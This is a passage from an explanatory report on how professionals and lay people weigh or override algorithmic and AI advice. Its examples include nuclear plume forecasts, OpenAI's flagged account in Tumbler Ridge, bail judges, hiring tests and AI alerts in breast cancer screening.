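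Acting on a wrong forecast could also have done harm, because evacuation is itself dangerous. NAIIC counted 60 hospital and nursing-home patients who died in March from complications of the evacuation. In 2016, Japan's new nuclear regulator decided not to use SPEEDI in decisions on protecting residents, arguing that the forecasts were unreliable and that evacuations based on them could cause confusion and increase exposure to radiation. The Science Council of Japan's *Proposals from Academia for More Resilient Nuclear Disaster Countermeasures* (2023) called for reversing this decision, because measurements may be missing in an accident, as they were in 2011, and can never show where a plume will go next. The government has allowed local authorities to use forecasts on their own responsibility, an arrangement the council called abnormal.

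### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its systems had flagged an account belonging to her in June 2025, and that it had banned the account but had not told the police.

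O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision not to refer the account to the police in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. CGTN (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described violent scenarios and that staff debated whether to contact law enforcement.

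The company says it was applying a reporting threshold, not disbelieving the system. The reviewers agreed that the account had broken the rules and banned it for that reason. The system had not forecast an attack, either. It flags conversations that resemble the kinds the company wants a person to examine. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing what a user intends.

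Attacks, like pipeline leaks, are so rare that even a good system will mostly flag users who never carry one out. Suppose that one user in 10 million will carry out an attack within a year, and that flagged users are 5,000 times as likely as the average user to do so. If the company referred every flagged account, the police would receive about 2,000 reports for each one that concerned a future attacker. Human review can improve these odds, so the reviewers' criteria matter a great deal.

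The threshold was still open to criticism, especially its requirement that a threat be imminent, because OpenAI could see only part of a person's life. The police might have known about other warning signs, and the flag could have meant more to them than it did to OpenAI. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account.

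After the ban, the attacker used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the attacker's name became public. The system had missed the account until then, so there was no output for anyone to override.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. According to O'Leary's letter, they asked for a direct point of contact between the company and the Canadian police, which OpenAI agreed to set up. No one knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

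### Record rain and record heat

Twice in recent years, weather forecasters have published model output that exceeded anything in their records. In August 2017, computer models predicted that Hurricane Harvey would drop several feet of rain on the Texas coast. The day before landfall, the National Hurricane Center warned of up to 35 inches in places, and two days after landfall it raised that figure to 50 inches. The highest measured total was 60.58 inches, a record for a tropical storm or hurricane in the United States.

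The predicted rainfall totals were extraordinary, but familiar processes could explain them. Forecasters expected the winds that usually push a hurricane inland to fade, leaving Harvey almost stationary beside the warm Gulf of Mexico, which would keep supplying it with moisture. Half an inch of rain an hour is common in a hurricane, and over four days it adds up to 48 inches. A forecaster could therefore check each part of the forecast separately and find that only the storm's duration was unusual. The published maximum still rose in steps and ended about 10 inches too low, so forecasters may have held back somewhat, or the models may have underestimated rainfall in the worst-hit places.

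In late June 2021, models predicted temperatures in the Pacific Northwest far above any recorded there. The National Weather Service office in Seattle said it had no earlier local event to compare with the forecast, but published it anyway. Portland, Oregon, reached 116°F, nine degrees above its previous record. The village of Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6°C, above Canada's previous record of 45°C.

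Forecasters had good evidence for the heat several days ahead. Weather centres run each model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and these runs consistently predicted an exceptionally strong area of high pressure, as did models from different centres. The models share many observations and much of their physics, so their agreement was not fully independent, but it made a fault in one program an unlikely explanation for the forecast.

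These forecasters also had advantages that the *Columbia* and Fukushima specialists lacked. They compare their models with the weather every day, so they know how the models tend to err, although no one had tested the models on heat this extreme in that region. Crater's users had never seen it applied to a shuttle in orbit, and SPEEDI's users had run it mainly in drills. Weather services normally issue warnings themselves, so the forecasters did not have to persuade another agency to publish.

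A panel convened by British Columbia's chief coroner found that public agencies had been slow to respond after the national weather service issued its heat alerts. The heat killed 619 people in the province, many of them older people living alone.

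## How people weigh machine advice that contradicts them

The forecasters who published the record heat of 2021 accepted model output far outside their experience, while many of the operators and engineers in the earlier cases kept to their own view. Single cases cannot show how common each response is. Psychologists measure it by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise their answer. They express the result as the weight of advice:

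weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose an engineer thinks a pump has a 20% chance of failing this week. A monitoring program estimates 60%, and the engineer settles on 30%. The engineer gave the program's advice a weight of (30 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. If the plant stops a pump only when the engineer's estimate reaches 50%, this one keeps running, even though the program raised that estimate. An operator can therefore override a program after giving its advice some weight.

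The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0, which slightly raises the average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. It also found signs that some studies with low weights had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

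The more accurate the adviser, the more weight the advice should get. If two people make independent errors of about the same size, the best weight is 0.5, because their errors partly cancel out. If a person is typically wrong by 20 points and a machine by 10, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the machine's advice is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8. An average weight of 0.39 is therefore a little low for advice from an equally accurate adviser and much too low for advice from a far more accurate machine.

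### Discounting without a machine

People also give too little weight to advice from other people. In 1997 Harvey and Fischer, who were the first to report the measure, asked participants to estimate the number of infected cattle in Britain and then showed them advice supposedly from others doing the same task. The weights were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022).

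Psychologists have several explanations for why people discount advice, which can all be true at once. People know the reasons for their own answer but often see only the adviser's conclusion. They may also adjust their first number too little, or be overconfident. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that confidence in the first decision and low trust in the advice together predict how much people discount it.

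Better information about the adviser does not remove the bias. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers also described the participant's and the adviser's abilities. Participants responded sensibly to differences between advisers but still favoured their own judgement when they were no more accurate than the adviser. On average they missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

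*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports that people consistently give their earlier belief too much weight when the new information is somebody else's opinion. When they revise a probability after seeing other kinds of evidence, they sometimes give that belief too much weight and sometimes too little, so the bias is not a general reluctance to learn.

People give more weight to advice from an adviser with a good reputation. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.48 when the description of the adviser suggested high-quality advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice, though the last two did not differ reliably. If this holds for machines, people may give a new machine with no track record little more weight than one they know to be poor.

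### Advice far from the first answer

Outputs that operators suppress are usually far from what they expected, and early experiments by Yaniv and others found that people give advice less weight the further it lies from their first answer. One explanation is that people reject advice that seems extreme. They might move 10 points towards advice that is 30 points away, but only 5 points towards advice that is 60 points away. Another is that people move further towards more distant advice, but each extra point of disagreement moves them less than the one before. They would then move perhaps 15 points towards the more distant advice. The weight, meaning the share of the distance they move, falls from 0.33 to 0.08 under the first explanation and to 0.25 under the second, but people move fewer points only under the first.

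Recent evidence favours the second explanation. Schultze and colleagues found no strong reversal in six experiments with general-knowledge questions, and Pálfi and colleagues found none among 157 British family doctors. The doctors estimated the chance that hypothetical patients had bowel cancer, then saw the figure from QCancer, a risk calculator based on patient records. Each extra point of disagreement moved the doctor's estimate by about 0.78 points when the two figures were close, and still by about 0.6 points when they were 50 points apart.

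The doctors gave the calculator's figure an average weight of 0.54, one of the highest in this research, but only 12% of their final answers fell near the middle between their first estimate and that figure. In 29% of responses the doctor kept the first estimate, and in 27% the doctor adopted the calculator's figure. Doctors who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less. Telling half of the doctors how researchers had built and tested the calculator made no clear difference.

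The researchers thought the best weight to give the calculator's advice was close to 1. They had limited the case descriptions to facts the calculator uses, so the doctors had almost no information that it lacked. The doctors also knew that the study was about algorithms, which may have attracted those who liked them. In an earlier study, 15 family doctors used the calculator in consultations with actors, and the experienced ones said they ignored it when it conflicted with their own judgement.

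It is sometimes reasonable for people to give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. A large gap means that the person or the machine is badly wrong, and some outputs are so odd that a fault is the most likely cause. An experiment can distinguish this caution from stubbornness only if participants know how often the machine makes large errors.

### Aversion and appreciation

Researchers have disputed for a decade whether people distrust algorithms as such. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people do once they have seen an algorithm make a mistake. In their experiments, participants chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a human. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. *Algorithm Aversion*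 attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They showed people numerical advice and said it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

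The two studies differ in what participants had seen and what they could do. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing it make errors, while Logg's had no results to judge it by. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster, while Logg's could move their own estimate part of the way toward the algorithm's. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 has used it, but might still keep their own answer if forced to pick one. When Logg and her co-authors made people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened.

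Appreciation in this sense means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than another person's. Someone who gives the algorithm a weight of 0.4 and the other person 0.3 shows appreciation but may still be giving the algorithm too little weight. Pálfi and colleagues report that the weight on algorithmic advice was between 0.35 and 0.45 in several of Logg's tasks. Among national security professionals it was only 0.15 to 0.30, even on subjects outside their expertise. A control-room operator is closer to Dietvorst's participants, because the operator has often seen the machine fail and has to decide whether to act.

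Later work gives little support to the idea that people generally distrust algorithms, and it shows that thinking well of a machine need not change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or having no discussion. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

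Giving up on a machine after an error can also be the right decision. In the quiz tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering before they did. One AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams. Teams muted too late in 73% of decisions and too early in 18%.

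### The radiologists

Professionals can misuse correct advice without distrusting the machine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first version 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Some read the same X-ray with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart.

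The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But showing the radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. In a survey afterwards, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate.

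To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which each piece of evidence can count for more or less than it should:

odds after the AI's prediction = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

If the AI's evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, both exponents should be 1. The estimates were 0.88 for d, which applies to the radiologist's own odds, and 0.26 for b, which applies to the AI's evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then gives a prediction that is nine times as common in patients who have the condition as in those who don't. The odds should become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated exponents, the radiologist would report about 34%.

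The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray. If a faint shadow had already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI prediction based on that shadow added little new evidence.

Some discount is correct when two pieces of evidence overlap, so 0.26 overstates how far the radiologists undervalued the AI. When the researchers assumed that radiologists did allow for the overlap, the estimate of b rose to 0.53, still well below 1, but that version fitted the data worse.

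Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself have made any decision worse, because a radiologist who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. The AI therefore helped when it gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

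Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how close these answers came to the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The results were similar under several other definitions of accuracy. They varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it.

### How often people reject correct advice

Confidence strongly affects whether people give up their own answer. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%. Seeing the AI's answers raised participants' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, well short of the roughly 76% they could have expected by always accepting those answers.

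Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%, an odds ratio of 0.58. A person with a 50% chance of switching at a confidence of 3 would have a 37% chance at 4 and a 25% chance at 5. This would be sensible if confident people were usually right, but much of their confidence was probably misplaced, since it averaged 3.66 when only 37% of answers were correct. With so few participants, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75.

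Expertise can have a similar effect. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right 80% of the time. Averaged over the four ways of presenting its advice, tutors answered about 18% of the questions the AI got right incorrectly, compared with about 11% for non-tutors. The difference was clear in three of the four, but when the AI gave its reasons in text alone, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

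The tutors were also better at resisting the AI when it was wrong. They gave the wrong answer on about 70% of those questions, compared with about 80% for the others. Because the AI was usually right, this caution lost them more correct answers than it gained. With AI help, they got about 72% of answers right and the others about 76%, while the AI alone got 80%. Without the AI, the tutors had done no better than the others, so their training seems to have made them more independent but not more accurate at this task.

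The 23 experienced quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* rejected correct advice much less often. They agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. They missed correct help in 3.9% of opportunities, and wrong AI answers misled them 1.7% of the time, but the two rates have different denominators.

| Task | Who took part | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
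| Quiz questions | 9 teams | Team began with a wrong answer and did not adopt a correct AI answer | 3.9% |
| Judging praise, AI verdict only | 48 non-tutors | Wrong answer although the AI was right | 13.4% |
| Judging praise, AI verdict only | 47 tutors | Wrong answer although the AI was right | 20.6% |
| Logic questions from a law-school admission test, AI answer only | 20 people | Wrong answer although the AI was right | 37.5% |

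These rates can't be combined into a single measure of human stubbornness. In the praise task, tutors who saw no AI verdict got 25.1% of the same kind of question wrong, so the AI did correct some errors. In the quiz, players had no answer or little confidence in their answer about half the time, which left little for the AI to contradict. They adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of those cases.

The quiz players behaved very differently when one AI supported their mistake. If one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The operators in the Marshall control room were in a similar position, because the analyst's diagnosis supported the harmless explanation they already had in mind.

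People also struggle to catch a machine's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from adopting correct suggestions, and people did not reliably improve on questions the AI got wrong. Across all tasks, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which leaves little room for people to correct the AI by overriding it. There is probably less room with today's models, which are much stronger than the small one in this study.

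### Rare events in the laboratory

Experiments cannot easily reproduce how rare pipeline ruptures and missile attacks are. If an event happens in one hour in 10,000, and 200 volunteers each watch a screen for two hours, there is only about a 4% chance that any of them will see it. Researchers therefore make the event common, which also makes alarms more believable. A volunteer who has dealt with ten real faults in an afternoon has good reason to believe the next alarm, while an operator who has never seen one in 20 years has to rely on a probability they have no experience of.

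Most of these experiments also differ from real operations in treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. A volunteer who rejects unlikely outputs may do well under those rules, but that does not show what the same person would do if a missed leak were a thousand times worse than an unnecessary shutdown.

The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggest that paying people small amounts for accuracy makes them more likely to override an AI's advice, and more accurate as a result. That result depends on how often the advice is wrong. It is unclear whether the fear of causing a disaster, or of being blamed for a needless shutdown, would influence people in the same direction.

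The participants in these experiments are rarely people who do the job. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. The radiologists and family doctors are exceptions, but both groups knew that their answers would not affect a patient. They also worked alone, whereas the operators at Marshall had to persuade an analyst, shift leads and a supervisor. Records of professionals doing real work include those pressures, but nobody set the right answers in advance.

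## Whether professionals' overrides improve on the machine

The best-known cases of operators disbelieving a machine are famous because the machine was right. Suppose operators override 1,000 alarms in a year, 990 of them false. The ten real alarms lead to spills, inquiries and newspaper stories, while the false ones are only recorded in a log. Anyone who collects the published cases will find ten overrides, all mistaken, although the operators were right 99% of the time. A few correct overrides, such as those of the false missile warnings, also become famous, but only because so much was at stake.

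Famous cases can therefore show how disbelief arises, but not how often it is mistaken. To measure that, researchers need records of every override, including the uneventful ones. Retailers, employers, courts and hospitals keep some of these records. The people in most of them were making real decisions, unlike the volunteers in laboratory studies. But researchers may be unable to observe what would have happened without the override, so they have to estimate it.

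### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas in the 1950s and found that the formulas usually did at least as well. He also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction.

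The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify, clearly decisive, and too rare for the formula to have accounted for it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes the legal version of this argument, that judges may need the power to override an algorithm when its data contain errors or the case has unusual facts.

Meehl also warned that people find broken legs too readily. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right and a person overrides ten of them. If the person has found the ten wrong ones, all 100 final answers are right. If the person picks ten at random, nine of the overrides will probably replace a right answer with a wrong one, leaving 82 right. To break even, at least five of the ten overridden predictions must be wrong. The person therefore has to find a group of cases in which a formula that is usually right is wrong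 half the time. (This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.)

### Sales forecasts

Overrides are easiest to judge in sales forecasting, because the company finds out how much it sold whichever forecast it used. If the software forecasts 100 units, a planner changes this to 120 and the company sells 115, the planner has cut the error from 15 units to 5. But a shop cannot sell goods it never ordered, so a planner who wrongly lowers a forecast may also reduce sales and hide the mistake.

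In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. Planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Lowering a forecast was more likely to help than raising it, which suggests the planners were too optimistic.

The broken-leg argument would explain the difference between large and small changes. A planner who halves a forecast probably has a specific reason, such as the loss of a big customer, while one who adds 3% is more likely to be tinkering.

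In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a retailer that measured how merchants' power to overrule the company's software affected profits. Overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. These products have a short sales history, so the software has little data and a merchant's knowledge is more useful.

### Hiring

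An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) dealt with this problem in *Discretion in Hiring* by comparing managers at 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, and some did so much more often than others.

Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who seemed to overrule the test more made worse hires on average. If they had overruled it because they had learned something useful about an applicant, their hires should have been at least as good as their colleagues' hires. An earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring*, covering 131 locations, measured the quality of a hire by how long the person stayed and found that introducing the test had improved it by about 15%.

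The comparison shows that the managers who made many exceptions made too many, but some of those exceptions may still have been good. Length of stay also measures only part of a worker's value. A manager might reasonably prefer someone who is excellent for six months to someone who is mediocre for two years.

### Bail

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Their overrides are harder to assess than a manager's, because jailing a defendant prevents the event that the algorithm predicts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to assess these overrides, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020.

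The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of being arrested again. It recommended detaining about 16% of them. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

Some of these overrides reflect a judge's views on jailing rather than a different prediction. A judge who thinks the city jails too many people may release defendants while agreeing with the algorithm that they are risky. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how often the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

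The judge had sent some of those 80 to jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. For each range of scores, the economists plotted every judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who got into trouble, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line is an estimate of the share who would have got into trouble if the judges had released everyone in that range.

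By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the people they released missed court or were arrested again 2.4 percentage points more often than the same number of people chosen by the algorithm would have. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have, though that figure has a wide margin of error. The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

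The totals also show the judges' mistakes. About 15.9% of the defendants they released got into trouble, but an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83%, this implies a rate of roughly 9% among those they jailed. The judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer on average than the people they released. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of trouble per released person but raised the total from about 13.2 to 14.7 cases per 100 defendants.

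### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Neither years of experience nor a law degree distinguished them. The only characteristic that clearly did was a past career in law enforcement, which was less common among the better judges. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases could be expected to do about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck alone does not explain the differences.

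To test whether the judges had useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked, Angelova and her co-authors built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they were adding useful knowledge. The worse judges did less well than theirs, so what they added was mostly noise.

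Judges had few chances to learn of a decisive fact that the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report did include facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or a court officer's note that the defendant might harm someone. Such notes of aggravating factors appeared in about 10% of cases. The worse judges gave these notes too little weight and gave too much to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

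They also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results. In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

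The judges do not appear to have been pursuing an aim other than the one the economists measured. The law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result hardly changed when the economists weighted offences by their cost to society. The judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the worse judges had not traded accuracy for racial fairness.

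In Kentucky, by contrast, overrides made racial disparities worse. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges there ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The state had introduced its risk tool to reform bail, but disparities grew and releases did not rise overall.

These results depend on the judges and the algorithm studied. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a randomised trial of a different bail score, found signs that the recommendations were harsher than necessary. If so, a judge who overrode them by releasing more people could have been correcting a fault in the tool. Whether a recommendation is too harsh depends on how much harm one thinks a needless stay in jail does.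 Angelova and her co-authors avoided that question by holding each judge's release rate fixed.

### Computer prompts in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best chance to check overrides, because a cancer that specialists miss will usually become apparent later. In many European programmes, two specialists read each woman's X-rays separately. If either suspects cancer, a further discussion determines whether to recall her for more tests.

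In the late 1990s, software began to mark suspicious spots on these X-rays. In *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues gave eight radiologists 300 old examinations, including 66 with cancers that the original readers had missed. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the software's correct marks.

That figure comes from unusually difficult cases and poor software. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*, the software made about 600 incorrect marks across the 300 examinations, or about nine for every missed cancer in the set. The radiologists correctly ignored most of them. The prompts still raised the share of cancers they caught from 58% to 64% and increased recalls by a similar proportion.

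Readers ignored far fewer correct prompts when the cancers were more typical. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* describes a study of 201 cancers in which a single reader using the software ignored 16 correctly marked cases. The reader ignored only 5% of correctly marked masses but 12 of 31 subtle abnormalities.

### What happens to AI flags in working clinics

Newer AI systems are more selective than the old software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened in Germany between 2021 and 2023. The AI included a "safety net" alert. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

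Radiologists accepted the alert 1,077 of the 2,233 times it appeared, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected it the other 1,156 times. Eisemann and her co-authors could not tell whether those rejections were correct and left the question to a follow-up after two to three years.

PRAIM also recorded cases where readers overrode the AI's "normal" label. The AI gave this label to more than half of all scans, but readers using it sent 8,032 of those scans for discussion and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. These overrides found one cancer for every 95 recalls, while accepted alerts found one for every two or three. The 20 women benefited from a reader's doubt, or at least were diagnosed earlier, but the other 1,885 recalls were unnecessary.

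In Sweden, the ScreenTrustCAD trial used AI as an extra reader, and radiologists discussed any scan that a person or the AI had flagged before deciding whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for 54,991 women. Radiologists recalled 14.2% of women whose scans only one radiologist had flagged, compared with 4.6% of those whose scans only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after only the AI had flagged their scans had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist had.

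This is weaker evidence than it looks that the radiologists demanded more of the AI than of a colleague, because the percentages describe only the women they recalled. If the AI's flags included a few obvious cancers and many obvious mistakes, while a radiologist's flags were nearly all borderline, a panel that applied the same standard to both would recall few of the AI's cases but find cancer in a large share of those it recalled. The researchers also noted that the AI's cases might contain signs that radiologists find harder to see. To settle the matter, they planned to count the cancers that later appeared in the women who were not recalled.

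*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a Scottish study that recorded why readers dismissed the AI's flags. Readers saw the AI's opinion only after the normal process had ended without a recall. The AI flagged 1,345 of the women who had not been recalled. Readers looked again, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. In four of the 11 cases, the readers had already discussed the scan once and decided against a recall.

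The most common reason readers gave for dismissing a flag was that the breast had not changed noticeably since an earlier scan (53.6% of 1,290 dismissals). In another 30.2%, they said the marked area looked benign. Readers spent 30 seconds or less on most of these reviews, but three of the 11 cancers turned up in reviews that short.

| Country | When people saw the AI's flag | Flags that led to a recall | Recalled women who had cancer |
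|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | After one reader had judged the scan normal | 24% | 38% |
| Sweden | In a discussion, when neither radiologist had flagged the scan | 4.6% | 22% |
| Scotland | After the normal process had ended without a recall | 4.1% | 20% |

The German radiologists were not necessarily more trusting. Only 0.9% of the scans they read with the AI led to an alert, while the Scottish AI flagged about 12% of all the women in the study after the readers had cleared them. When a system flags more scans, a larger share of its flags will usually be wrong, so its users should dismiss more of them. The share they dismiss therefore doesn't measure stubbornness unless we also know what share of the flags were correct.

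### Dismissed flags whose outcome is known

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months of their scans, information the other studies lacked. They had it because the scans, of about 45,600 women at two London centres, had been taken years earlier. An AI made by Google replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then settled the cases on which the first reader and the AI disagreed, and at one centre they also reviewed cases that both had marked for recall.

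The pairs overruled the AI's recall for 2,307 women who did not have cancer and for 93 who did. By simple count, about 96% of these overrides were right. The comparison with the bail judges is limited because the two machines had different purposes. The AI in London was meant to flag many doubtful cases for people to check, so most of its flags were false and a person who dismissed one was likely to be right.

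A simple count also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless recall. There were about 25 correct dismissals for each wrong one, so dismissing the whole group was worthwhile only if missing a chance to find a cancer is less than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. People will disagree about that, but in ordinary screening at the same centres, readers accepted between four and five needless recalls for each woman with cancer. The dismissals were reasonable by that standard, though readers would have done better still by picking out more of the 93.

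The overrides removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before the pairs made their decisions, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between a clear scan and the next appointment), compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After the decisions, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The overrides also removed most of this advantage for cancers found at the next screening round, three years later.

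Some studies run an AI on old scans and count the cancers it would have caught. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* found in 2025 that an AI flagged about 41% of later interval cancers. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because people would dismiss some of those flags.

### Right about the woman, wrong about the place

Many of the 93 mistakes are less clear-cut than they appear. Warren's team knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. For 36 of them, the AI correctly detected cancer but marked the wrong place, directing the readers to healthy tissue. The San Pedro Bay controllers had a similar problem when a correct leak alarm gave the wrong location. The AI marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24 of the 84 scans, and marked it along with other areas in another 20.

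The readers also had earlier scans, which the AI did not look at, for about three quarters of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the cases they settled in the AI part of the study. When they had these scans, they often said that seeing them had changed their decision. Earlier scans are the nearest thing in breast screening to a broken leg, and they were a common reason for dismissing flags in Scotland too. They are usually a good reason, since a harmless lump may look the same for years. But a lack of change only makes cancer less likely, and some of the readers in London may have treated it as ruling cancer out.

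Whether a dismissal counts as a mistake also depends on how long researchers follow patients. The original screening had found 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 appeared before the next appointment and 52 at the next round. A study that stopped at the first screening would have counted those 80 dismissals as correct. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) makes a similar point about AI recalls that look like false positives at first. The results from Germany, Sweden and Scotland do not yet include this kind of follow-up.

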